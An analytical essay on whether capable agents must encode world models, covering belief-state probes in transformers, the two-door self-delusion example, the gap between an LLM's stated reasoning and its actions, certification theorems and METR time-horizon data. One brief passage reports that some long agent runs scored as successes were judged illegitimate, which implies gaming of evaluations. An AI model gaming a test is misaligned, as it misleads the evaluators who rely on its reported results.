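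For one source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the map recovered this pattern from the activations. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared on held-out data, but collapsed when the researchers shuffled the belief labels. A second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched the true distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. They matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31, so the network had kept distinctions that its next prediction did not require.

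These networks were trained only on one tiny artificial language. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six pretrained language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on text from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The language models read sequences of 20,000 letters without further training. Belief states could again be read from their activations, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the represented belief with an unrelated one made the predictions much worse, which indicates that the models used the represented belief to predict.

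Balcells and colleagues compared the output of Qwen3.5-9B with predictors that are given a source's statistics but only its most recent letters. For the typical source in each family, the model's output was about as accurate as a predictor given the last three to five letters. In most cases, a separate readout fitted to the model's internal layers predicted the next letter better than the output did. A model can therefore hold information that its output only partly reflects, even when its only task is prediction.

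Evidence from ordinary-looking text is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write normal prose while steering its activations in one of eight directions. At each token, the active direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved around a ring. A new network with 110 million parameters, trained on the resulting text, tracked the hidden direction with an R² of 0.49. The direction it rated most probable was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing.

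A control network makes this result harder to interpret. Jerpelea trained it on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving to a neighbour on the ring. It still reached an R² of 0.41 on the original documents, so most of the first network's success seems to come from recognizing the current direction in the words. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to learning how the hidden state changes, and this part most resembles the theorem's world model.

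*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) brings the experiments closer to agents, with transformers trained on the joint record of two simple automata that each react to the other's output. The networks formed a separate belief state for each automaton, with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one automaton with a belief from a different history moved the prediction about 98% of the way to what that history would imply. With three hidden states for each automaton and three possible signals, separate beliefs need 10 dimensions instead of 26.

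The results of Ehrlich and colleagues support Andreas's claim that a predictor can represent agents without being one, though the researchers could not steer every process they tried. They also prove that any joint process can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. The informative finding is therefore that the network learned this description, since the fact that it fits some text is no evidence that agents produced the text.

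In all these experiments, the network's predictions have no effect on how the source behaves. The theorem's world model concerns what happens when the agent acts. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, also requires any useful world model to predict how an environment changes under intervention, as well as how observations vary together.

### The two doors

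A perfect predictor can fail this demand. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a puzzle about two boxes, one of which holds a prize, adapted here to use doors. A hidden coin toss decides whether a prize goes behind the left or right door. An expert who has seen the coin opens the correct door, and a log records the choice and the result but not the coin. A language model then trains on many such logs.

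In the logs, the expert opens each door half the time and always wins. The model learns this perfectly, so it gives "left" a probability of ½, and after "left" it predicts a prize with certainty. When the model itself chooses, it picks left or right at random and wins half the time, but it predicts certain success every time.

The error comes from treating its own choice as if the expert had made it. By Bayes' rule, an expert's choice of left reveals the coin:

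P(coin left | expert picks left) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The model has not seen the coin, so its own choice gives it no information about the coin. The correct calculation keeps the coin at even odds, so the chance of success is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Ortega and colleagues describe this as treating the action as an intervention instead of as evidence, and they call the mistaken inference a self-delusion.

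| Case | Probability that the coin says left | Predicted chance of a prize | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert picks left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The model picks left and treats this as evidence | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| The model picks left and treats this as an intervention | ½ | ½ | ½ |

More logs of the same kind would not help, because the model already predicts them perfectly. In a second game, there is no coin, and the host puts the prize behind whichever door the player chooses. This game produces identical logs, but a model that picks left wins every time. The chance of winning after choosing left is ½ in the first game and 1 in the second, and the logs can't be used to determine which game is being played. A calibrated model of text therefore need not contain the transition probabilities for its own actions. Ortega and colleagues make the general point that calculating the effect of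 an intervention requires knowing what causes what.

The mistake can also affect later choices. Suppose the coin is fixed throughout and the expert picks the correct door 95% of the time. The correct door pays out in 60% of rounds and the wrong one in 40%. If the model picks left and loses, the chance that left is correct falls to 40%. A model that counts its own choice as evidence estimates that chance at 93% and picks left again about 88% of the time. Each further choice of left strengthens the false belief more than a loss weakens it.

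Telling the model in its prompt that the following game ends in a win, so that it continues with a winner's actions, does not solve the problem. Every player in the two-door logs wins, so the prompt changes nothing. Ortega and colleagues show that conditioning on a desired outcome is itself a choice by the user, and can introduce false evidence about the hidden state in the same way. This matters for any attempt to turn a predictor into a goal-conditioned policy by adding a goal to its prompt.

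The delusion does not arise when the log includes everything the expert used to decide. If the model can see the coin, it can copy the expert and win every time. Ortega and colleagues add that observations are often rich enough to reveal the task, which makes the problem less severe. The 2025 theorem also does not cover the two-door case, because it assumes that the agent sees the full state.

Unlike the logs, real training text also includes explanations of games, reports of experiments and discussions of why someone's success did not carry over to an imitator. A model that has read the rules of the two-door game can work out that its own chance is ½. The example proves that predicting behaviour is not always enough for acting well. How often language models make this error depends on how much of the relevant cause and effect their training text describes, and on whether they use that information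 when they act.

### Stating the right action and taking another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a language model follows its own correct reasoning. The task was a bandit problem, in which a player chooses repeatedly among ten options with unknown average payoffs. A model from Google's Gemma 2 family had to write out the calculation for a standard rule and then act on it. The rule favours options with high payoffs so far and adds a bonus for those rarely tried. The model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time. When it was correct, the model took the option with the best record so far 58% of the time and the option that the rule recommended only 21%.

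On the prediction view, the calculation and the choice are two pieces of text, and each can be a likely continuation even if the choice doesn't follow from the calculation. The result may also have other explanations, such as a habit of repeating rewarded actions that affects the network's choice more than its written reasoning does. That explanation is compatible with the network having goals, since an agent with goals can have bad habits.

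Either way, the gap affects what the theorem's procedure would recover. The outsider sees only the first action, so they cannot distinguish a model that encodes the odds but does not use them from one that does not encode them. Balcells and colleagues found that internal layers predict better than the final output, which suggests that some information is lost even before a model has to choose an action.

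### Training on consequences

One objection is that few people now use pure predictors. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, and they train agents by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that led to high reward. Shanahan and colleagues limit their discussion to models before this stage. The argument in *Simulators* also assumes that a network's outputs have no consequences during training. janus contrasts prediction, which judges each output directly, with reward for whole sequences of actions, and associates such reward with agents. The essay's argument therefore does not cover a model trained on the results of its actions.

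Some defenders of the view extend it to these models anyway. Alexander (2023), in *Janus' simulators*, describes a chatbot trained on human feedback as still a simulator, but one fixed in the role of a helpful assistant. This may describe the model's psychology well, but it matters little for the theorem, because a network that reliably plays one competent character is easier to treat as one policy than a network whose character changes with every prompt.

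A model that only predicts text may still influence what later models learn. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* describes a feedback loop in which a model produces a good explanation of a formula, people repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those. Later training then reinforces whatever computation produced the explanation. This could favour outputs that spread, even without a reward signal. The size of the effect depends on how much of the training text derives from earlier models' output. The selection also acts across generations of models, which is very different from a model steering towards a goal within a single task.

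Reinforcement learning narrows the gap between stated and chosen actions. Schmied and colleagues used it to train Gemma 2 models on their own reasoning in bandit problems and tic-tac-toe. Afterwards the models explored more and acted more often on what they had worked out. These were small models from 2024 playing short games, so the results are little evidence of how large the gap is in current agents. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, because reward depends on the action taken, so a model gets no reward for good reasoning that it then ignores. The Qwen Team also found that models perform better later if they first learn to predict an environment, which suggests that trained agents use their predictions.

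However, a model can learn to make better choices without learning to make better predictions. Suppose the coin in the two-door game is biased and puts the prize behind the left door 70% of the time. A model that imitates the expert's frequencies picks left 70% of the time and wins 58% of its games (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Reinforcement learning can teach it to always pick left and win 70%, the best possible result without seeing the coin. But the usual methods score only the tokens that the model writes. The results of its actions are only input, so training does not directly correct its predictions of them. The model could therefore always pick left and still predict with certainty that it will win whichever door it opens. Ortega and colleagues propose training a model on corrections to its own actions as well as on records of an expert's actions. Training the model to predict the results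 of its own games would also expose the error, because left wins only 70% of the time in those games.

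## The view that the guarantee holds only where the agent is reliable

The first two views apply to a system as a whole, while the third applies separately to each part of the agent's environment. On this view, the agent must have an accurate model only of the parts where it is reliable. A coding agent that handles a test suite well but often breaks the database must therefore have a good model of the tests, but may know little about the database.

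Lu and colleagues argue for this view. They expect any agent in a large environment to be good at some things and bad at others. They also note that a long web task often depends on a single step, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form. The agent's worst goal determines a failure rate that covers all goals, so that rate hides this unevenness.

### Why small shortfalls grow with depth

Lu and colleagues begin with an impossibility result, Proposition 3.1, about deterministic policies that choose each action from the goal and the current state alone, with no memory of earlier steps. If such a policy is suboptimal for some goal, then for every failure rate δ below one there is a goal, possibly a very deep one, at which the policy does worse than δ allows.

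The proof repeats a goal, so the agent must achieve it, return to the start and achieve it again, N times in all. Suppose an agent achieves the goal once 95% as often as the best possible agent. If every repetition goes like the first, its relative success over all N is at most 0.95ᴺ, which is 77% for 5 repetitions and 49% for 14. Its shortfall from the best possible agent therefore exceeds δ = 0.2 by the fifth repetition and δ = 0.5 by the fourteenth.

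Lu and colleagues extend this conclusion to any non-optimal agent in their discussion, but the proposition supports only a weaker claim. The 2025 theorem fixes the depth and the failure rate in advance, and the proposition doesn't rule out any particular pair of these values. An agent that falls short by 0.1% each time needs 224 repetitions to exceed δ = 0.2.

The restriction to memoryless policies also matters. An agent with memory could be optimal at every goal except one and 5% short at that one, so it would satisfy δ = 0.05 at every depth. A memoryless policy fails for a simpler reason than compounding. It always takes the same action in the same state, so it can never complete the two-step goal "walk away from this door, then later come back and push it". The best possible agent always can, so the memoryless policy has a failure rate of one at depth two. Some diagnostic goals also require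 different actions in the same state, since an agent that starts at the door and picks the second branch must take action b there first and push there later.

Language models have memory, because their transcript records what they have tried. A model may therefore do better on the tenth repetition than on the first because it has seen what went wrong, or worse because its earlier mistakes mislead it. The proposition doesn't establish whether shortfalls compound, since that depends on how the particular agent behaves.

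### Testing one transition at a time

The positive result, Theorem 3.2, requires competence only at goals whose best chance of success depends on a single transition. For the sticky door, the outsider offers a choice between two branches:

- take action a now, then try the door m times and get through exactly r times;
- take action b now, then try the door m times and get through exactly r + 1 times.

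The 2025 proof compared "at most k" with "more than k". Here the agent compares two neighbouring counts, and their relative probability has a simple form:

Pr(X = r + 1) / Pr(X = r) = (m − r)/(r + 1) × P/(1 − P).

This ratio falls as r rises, and it equals one when r + 1 = (m + 1)P. The outsider asks about every r from 0 to m − 1 and records r*, the first value at which the agent chooses "exactly r". If the agent is perfect, P must lie between r*/(m + 1) and (r* + 1)/(m + 1), and the outsider estimates P as the midpoint. The goals must accept the successes in any order, because with a fixed order the ratio would be P/(1 − P) for every r and the agent would never switch.

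An imperfect agent again has some leeway. With 50 tries and P = 0.3, the chance of exactly 15 successes is 12.2% and the chance of exactly 16 is 11.5%, so an agent with δ = 0.1 may choose either. Its switch can fall at 14, 15 or 16, which gives estimates from 0.28 to 0.32. The general guarantee, which requires δ below ½, is

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

The first term shrinks as the number of tries, m, grows, but the second does not. Neighbouring counts near the peak of the distribution are almost equally likely, and the range of counts over which an agent may choose wrongly grows in proportion to m. In the 2025 procedure, this range is a fixed number of standard deviations, so it grows only with the square root of m. That procedure is less accurate with few tries, but its error bound keeps falling as m grows.

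For m = 50, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.3, the new bound is about 0.04, while the 2025 bound at n = 50 is about 0.10. This comparison makes the new result look better than it is, because Lu and colleagues also call the number of tries a depth in their theorem, and 50 tries make a goal of depth 101. The table compares the two bounds at equal depth.

| Goal depth | Tries | 2025 bound | Lu and colleagues' bound |
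|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 24 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.068 | 0.039 |
| 601 | 300 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 2,001 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.027 |

The new bound is about half the old one at moderate depths. The two are equal near depth 600, and beyond that the old one is smaller.

Restricting the result to one transition is less of a departure from the 2025 proof than it looks, because that proof also estimates each transition from its own diagnostic goals and so could be restated for a single transition. Lu and colleagues make this explicit and get more accuracy from shallow goals, which helps with agents that can't manage deep ones.

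### What the certificate certifies

Lu and colleagues provide a filtering algorithm to find the transitions where an agent meets the condition. It takes the true P as an input, asks the agent the m questions, and works out which values of P would make each answer acceptable for the chosen δ. If the agent switches its answer at some point and the true P is among the acceptable values for every answer, the algorithm certifies the transition and outputs the estimate.

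Checking an agent with this algorithm therefore requires knowing the true transition probability. Anyone who knows it can compare the agent's estimate with it directly, so the error bound gives them no new information about that transition. The certificate does show that none of the agent's first choices was worse than δ allows. It does not show that the agent can complete the goals, because the algorithm checks only first actions. An agent that picks the right branch and then fails to push the door would still pass.

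Lu and colleagues reply that only the filter uses the true probability, while the estimate comes from the agent's choices alone. They suggest taking the probability from a simulator, logs or targeted measurements, and they describe certification as a "scoped audit" in a trusted test environment. This is a sensible use, since a company could measure how often a payment service times out, check whether its agent's choices match that rate, and restrict the agent to operations where the two match. But an auditor can't use the certificate to find a world model of anything they haven't already measured. Lu and colleagues leave a test that doesn't need the true probability to future work.

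Without the answer key, the theorem still shows that if the agent is competent at these m goals, its choices encode P accurately. But the outsider has to assume that competence or measure it some other way.

Theorem 3.3 concerns outsiders who wrongly assume that the agent is reliable. Suppose an agent falls short by more than γ at every goal in some set, and an outsider explains its behaviour with a model of the world in which it would fall short by no more than a smaller amount δ. That model must be wrong about at least one transition. However, the guaranteed error is only 0.004 when γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, the depth is 50 and the best possible chance of success is 0.9. The proof also assumes that such a model exists, although the theorem states that one can be constructed.

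### The experiments

The main experiment has nearly the same set-up as the 20-state experiment by Richens and colleagues, including agents that plan with an explicit model. Lu and colleagues gave ten such agents 4,000 steps of random movement each and ran the filter on 100 transitions with true probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. The table shows the share that passed.

| δ | 25 tries | 100 tries | 400 tries |
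|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 35.7% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.10 | 46.0% | 29.2% | 24.7% |
| 0.15 | 53.5% | 40.2% | 35.0% |

The average error on certified transitions fell as the number of tries rose, while the error without the filter stayed high and flat. Lu and colleagues present the fall as confirmation of their bound. However, much of the improvement must come from how the filter selects transitions, because only the questions changed and the agents knew the same amount throughout. With more tries, the filter accepts a narrower range of answers around the true P, so it discards more of the transitions that the agents had wrong.

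The paper also compares how far each bound lies above the measured error. With 100 tries and δ = 0.01, the average gap is 0.0035 for its own bound and 0.053 for the 2025 bound. However, it calculates the 2025 bound using the number of tries where the formula calls for depth. Using the correct depth would lower the 2025 bound by about 30%, but it would still be far looser than the paper's own bound.

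Results from a second environment, based on Atari games and with 100 states, are hard to reconcile with the theorem. At δ = 0.01, the mean error rises from 0.028 with 10 tries to 0.053 with 100, but the theorem allows at most 0.008 with 100 tries, whatever the value of P. Either the figures contain a mistake or they measure something other than the error for certified transitions, which the paper reports elsewhere. Lu and colleagues say that the results support their main claims.

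A maze with 625 cells illustrates how an auditor might use certificates. Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door on certified transitions, and a pen and paper on transitions that had failed. The agent planned shortest routes on its own estimated map. It reached the key and the door reliably, but on the way to the pen and paper it walked into walls and got stuck in loops. A planner would be expected to behave this way if its map were accurate in only some places, and the filter had identified those places by using the true map.

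Lu and colleagues did not test a language model. How much their view implies about language-model agents depends on where those agents are reliable and for how long.

### How reliable current agents are

The most widely cited measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent is predicted to complete in half of its attempts. METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human expert's time.

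In November 2026, METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Performance is weaker where success is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

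Horizons are much shorter at higher reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, by METR's figures, the best public models in early 2026 had horizons of about 12 hours at 50% reliability and 1.5 hours at 80%. It adds that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

The figures are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a central time horizon estimate of 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and explains that the model had nearly exhausted METR's tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the doubling time.

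Work outside METR's task suite seems to be harder for agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that time horizons at 80% success extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

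For the third view, the spread of failures across tasks matters more than the average failure rate. METR describes how an agent based on GPT-5, with a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, performed on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its worst-case failure rate across these tasks is therefore one, so the 2025 theorem guarantees nothing about it. On the tasks where it always succeeded, its failure rate may be close to zero. Lu and colleagues expect this pattern, although a whole software task involves far more than one transition.

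### Whether the risk of failure is constant

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple model of METR's data in which an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is a half-life. One rationale Ord gives is that a task may be a series of steps, where failing any step ends the attempt. The repeated goals in Proposition 3.1 have the same structure.

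Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts a later analysis in which the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. In that analysis, the chance of success at a task of length t is

2^(−(t/T)ᵏ),

where T is the 50% horizon. A constant risk corresponds to k = 1. The estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, every one of them is significantly below 1, and the estimate for humans is about 0.37.

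The horizons that Metavert reports fit the revised model better. If T is 12 hours, a constant risk implies an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, while k = 0.6 implies 1.8 hours, much closer to the reported 1.5 hours. The two models' predictions differ far more at high reliability. The 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes with a constant risk and about 37 seconds with k = 0.6. Ord calls horizons at this level deeply uncertain, because curves that fit the data about equally well can differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

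This uncertainty affects the two bounds differently. People have completed most of METR's tasks, so the best possible chance of success is presumably close to one, and an 80% success rate corresponds to δ of about 0.2. At P = 0.3, Lu and colleagues' bound then can't fall below 0.07, however many tries the goal includes. At the 50% horizon, δ is about ½ and their theorem no longer applies, while the 2025 bound is only about 40% larger than for a perfect agent. Accurate guarantees from shallow goals therefore require high reliability, which is the hardest level to measure.

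### Why hours of work are not goal depth

The depth n in the theorems counts the sub-goals that a goal requires in a certain order, which is different from an agent's time horizon. "Make all the tests pass" has depth one, even if it takes a programmer a week and an agent thousands of commands. A person might need only ten minutes to run a list of 200 trivial commands in order, but that goal has depth 200.

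The diagnostic goals involve repeated tries, so they resemble the list of commands more than the week of programming. METR deliberately leaves out similar long tasks. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could divide them up and work in parallel. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. An agent could be good at such debugging and bad at keeping count of 50 attempts, or the reverse.

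The time a task takes a human is not a uniform scale of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

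Tests of execution on synthetic tasks, as in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), come closer to measuring depth because researchers can set the number of steps in each task. But carrying out many steps correctly isn't the same as weighing the odds of two outcomes, which the agent's first move in a diagnostic goal requires.

### What happens if errors compound

Suppose nevertheless, for illustration, that each extra sub-goal multiplies an agent's relative success by the same factor q, so that 1 − δ = qⁿ at depth n. The theorems depend on the failure rate on their own diagnostic goals, and nobody has shown that this rate takes that form for any language model.

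Deeper questions still allow more tries, but now they also raise the failure rate. The 2025 bound becomes

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)qⁿ) ),

which is smallest near n = 1 + 1/ln(1/q). For q = 0.99 the best depth is about 100, where the agent succeeds only 36% as often as it could. Past that point, deeper questions weaken the guarantee. The same substitution in Lu and colleagues' bound gives a much shallower optimum. The table shows the smallest value that each bound can reach when P = 0.5.

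| q | 2025 bound: best depth | Smallest value | Lu and colleagues' bound: best depth | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | about 20 | 0.27 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | about 100 | 0.12 | 13 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 0.037 | 57 | 0.035 |
| 0.9999 | about 10,000 | 0.012 | about 190 | 0.010 |

For an agent that loses 1% per sub-goal, neither theorem can guarantee an estimate much better than "between 0.4 and 0.6". For an agent that loses 0.1%, both theorems give a useful guarantee, but the newer one requires goals of depth 57 and the older one requires a depth of about 1,000. In testing a real system, that difference would matter more than the small differences in the smallest error each theorem can guarantee.

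The result also depends on how success declines with depth. With q = 0.99, relative success reaches one half at a depth of 69. If it reaches one half at the same depth but follows Ord's revised curve with k = 0.6, more failures come early and relative success is higher on deep goals. The smallest value of the 2025 bound then improves from 0.12 to 0.09, at a depth of about 300, while that of Lu and colleagues' bound worsens from 0.14 to 0.23.

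Time horizons don't determine q, because q also depends on how much human work one sub-goal corresponds to. For an agent with a half-life of 40 hours and a constant risk of failure, q is about 0.9997 if a sub-goal corresponds to a minute of human work, and the 2025 bound can fall to 0.02. If it corresponds to an hour, q is about 0.983 and the bound stays above 0.15.

A single q for the whole environment also conflicts with the unevenness METR observed. If an agent handles nine of ten transitions perfectly and the tenth with q = 0.9, the average is 0.99, which matches none of them. Both bounds keep shrinking for the nine as the questions get deeper, provided the agent can return for another try without using the tenth. The 2025 bound for the tenth never falls below 0.40 at P = 0.5, which is hardly better than knowing nothing.

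## What the states and actions are in text, chat and tool use

The calculations so far take the environment's states and actions as given. For a robot in a building, it is fairly obvious what these are. But a language model's output is at once a string of tokens, a message to somebody and often a command for a computer. Each description puts the boundary between agent and environment in a different place, and whether the theorem's assumptions hold can depend on which description is used. Even where they hold, the world model that the theorem guarantees may be trivial.

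### Tokens

Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning often treat text generation as a decision process. In *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), the state is all the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because it only appends the new token to the text. The model can also choose a special token that ends the text. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), this token leads to an absorbing state, which the process can never leave.

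Neither paper applies the 2025 theorem to this process. Every action makes the text longer, so no state recurs. A diagnostic goal with 25 tries needs 25 visits to the same state, so the best chance of completing either branch is zero. An agent that always fails therefore satisfies any failure rate, and we can learn nothing from its choices. Only goals with a single try are possible, and the result of that try is certain.

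*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which states can recur. A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at a time, called its context window. Once the window is full, the process deletes the oldest token each time it adds a new one. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, there are T^K possible full windows. The process never returns to shorter texts after the window has filled.

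The theorem's assumptions about the environment hold for the full windows, if we leave out the token that ends the text. The following derivation is not in the paper by Zekri and colleagues. There are finitely many states, the agent sees all of each one, and the rule for moving between them never changes. The agent can also get from any full window to any other by typing the new one out, which takes at most K tokens. Every transition has a probability of zero or one, so the outsider's procedure recovers them all without error. But the world model it recovers is only the rule that each new token goes at the end and the oldest is dropped, which contains nothing about language or the world that the text describes.

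Zekri and colleagues' model has no separate actions. Its transition probabilities are the language model's own token probabilities, so it contains no environment for an agent to learn about.

A sliding window can also erase the goal, because a language model reads its goal in the same window as everything else. The theorem's policy receives its goal separately from the state. Suppose the goal is to produce a certain full window 25 times, and that window doesn't include the wording of the goal. To succeed even once, the model has to erase its instructions and any record of earlier tries. A program could keep the instructions fixed at the top of the window, but then they would be part of the agent, and only the rest of the window would count as the state.

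Describing text generation as a decision process is not evidence of competence either. Rafailov and colleagues show that any language model's token probabilities are optimal for some reward function in this process, if the objective also includes a bonus for varied choices. Their argument doesn't depend on training, so it applies equally to a network with random weights. Savage's theorem has a similar problem, since one can fit beliefs to an agent that acts at random.

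### Conversations

*CPGD* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, contrasts the token-level process with a response-level one, in which the whole reply is a single action. If the process ends after one reply, as when a program grades one answer to each prompt, then every goal is about an immediate result. The agent is then like the myopic agents of Theorem 2, whose choices need not reveal any probabilities. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the usual way of training on human preferences combines the two descriptions, because the reward depends on the whole reply while the optimization proceeds token by token. The same training run can therefore be described as having one step or several hundred.

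*ArCHer* (2024), which presents a method for training agents over several turns, models a conversation as a process in which each action is an utterance, then constructs an equivalent process in which each action is a token. A model that writes token by token has the same expected reward in both, but the transitions differ. In the token-level process, most transitions only append a token, and the uncertainty comes at the end of each utterance, when the other party answers.

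At this level the user is the environment, and the transition probabilities are the probabilities of the user's possible replies. A model of these would be useful, but several assumptions fail. If the state is the transcript, it never recurs. If the state is what the user knows and wants, the language model cannot observe it, so the environment is only partially observable. Users also change during a conversation, and someone who has refused a request twice may answer differently the third time.

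Such changes do limited damage if they follow a fixed schedule. Suppose a user's chance of agreeing falls evenly from 0.5 on the first request to 0.1 on the last, whatever the agent does in between, and the answers are otherwise independent. The two branches' chances still add up to one, and the median number of successes is still within one of the mean. The outsider then recovers the average chance over all the requests, 0.3, which would be a poor estimate of the 0.5 chance on the first request.

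### Tools

For a scaffolded agent, the environment is everything that its commands can affect. Nayebi explains that the communicating assumption excludes environments with permanently isolated regions, and suggests that realistic control problems do not have such regions. Tool use seems to me an exception. An agent usually cannot unsend an email, and if it deletes a file with no backup, it cannot return to any state in which the file exists.

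The agent can try an irreversible action only once, so the outsider can offer only two branches: the action works or it fails. If an agent with δ = 0.2 chooses "works", P is at least 0.44, and if it chooses "fails", P is at most 0.56. The outsider learns almost nothing else, although irreversible actions are among the actions for which accurate estimates matter most.

A different goal would reveal more. The outsider could offer the agent a choice between these two branches:

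- send the message now and get a reply;
- go to the sticky door, try it m times and get through more than k times.

If the outsider already knows the odds for the door, varying k changes the second branch's chance of success by known amounts. The agent switches where the two branches seem about equally likely to succeed. With δ = 0.2 and a true chance of 0.3 for the reply, the agent must switch where the second branch's chance of success is between about 0.24 and 0.375. Goals of this kind need only one attempt at the irreversible action, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on δ and does not improve with more tries. The 2025 proof does not use such goals, so irreversibility is a clearer problem for its procedure than for the general idea of inferring a model from choices.

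Developers can also make a test environment reversible by letting the agent restore a saved copy of the machine. A restore command is a real version of the imaginary return action in the proof by Richens and colleagues. The recovered model then describes the test machine, but not the websites the agent visits or the people it messages, because restoring the machine does not restore them.

Websites also change over time, which distorts the estimate more when the agent can choose when to act. Suppose a site accepts 30% of submissions by day and 90% at night, and the outsider overlooks the time of day. The agent can submit by day when its goal calls for few successes and at night when it calls for many. With 25 tries and a threshold of 15, either branch succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, so the two chances no longer add up to one. A perfect agent switches at 16, which gives an estimate of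 0.64, and this matches neither the day rate nor the night rate. An agent with δ = 0.2 may switch anywhere from 9 to 21, so the estimate can be anything from 0.36 to 0.84.

The outsider can fix this by including the time of day in the state. Day and night then have separate transition probabilities, and both recur. This fix does not work for changes that happen only once. If a company redesigns its site, adding the version number to the state makes the environment stationary again, but the environment is no longer communicating because the agent can never return to the old version.

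The table compares the descriptions. The last row gives what a recovered world model would describe if the other assumptions held.

| | Growing text | Sliding window | Conversation | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Only with a length limit | Yes | Not if the state is the transcript | Yes, but very many |
| Agent can return to every state | No | Yes, among full windows | No | Only if it can undo its actions |
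| Constant probabilities | Yes | Yes | No | Often not |
| Agent sees the full state | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| What the model would describe | Adding a token | Adding a token and dropping the oldest | How the user replies | What commands do |

The theorem's conclusion is least interesting in the settings that best fit its assumptions. The best candidate for an informative application is a closed test machine with a restore command, but its size is still a problem.

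### The number of questions

Nayebi's count of the diagnostic goals is n × |A| × |S|², where n is the number of tries, |A| the number of actions and |S| the number of states, so it grows with the square of the number of states. For 20 states, 5 actions and 50 tries, the count is 100,000. For a million states, 100 actions and the same 50 tries, it is 5 × 10¹⁵, and an outsider who posed a thousand of these goals a second would need about 160,000 years. A million states is few for a computer, since a folder in which each of 20 files may be present or absent already has slightly more.

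Repeated halving finds each switching point with about 6 questions instead of 50. Skipping transitions that never happen, such as a delete command creating a new file, would remove most of the remaining questions. In the 20-state experiment, each action could lead to at most five states. If this were also true of the million-state environment, and the outsider knew which five, there would be 500 million transitions to test. That would take 3 billion questions, or about five weeks at the same rate.

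These figures limit how much an outsider can extract from the policy. They don't affect what it encodes, because Theorem 1 holds even if nobody queries the policy. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable procedures to future work, and note that the same information must also be in the network's activations, because the policy is a function of them.

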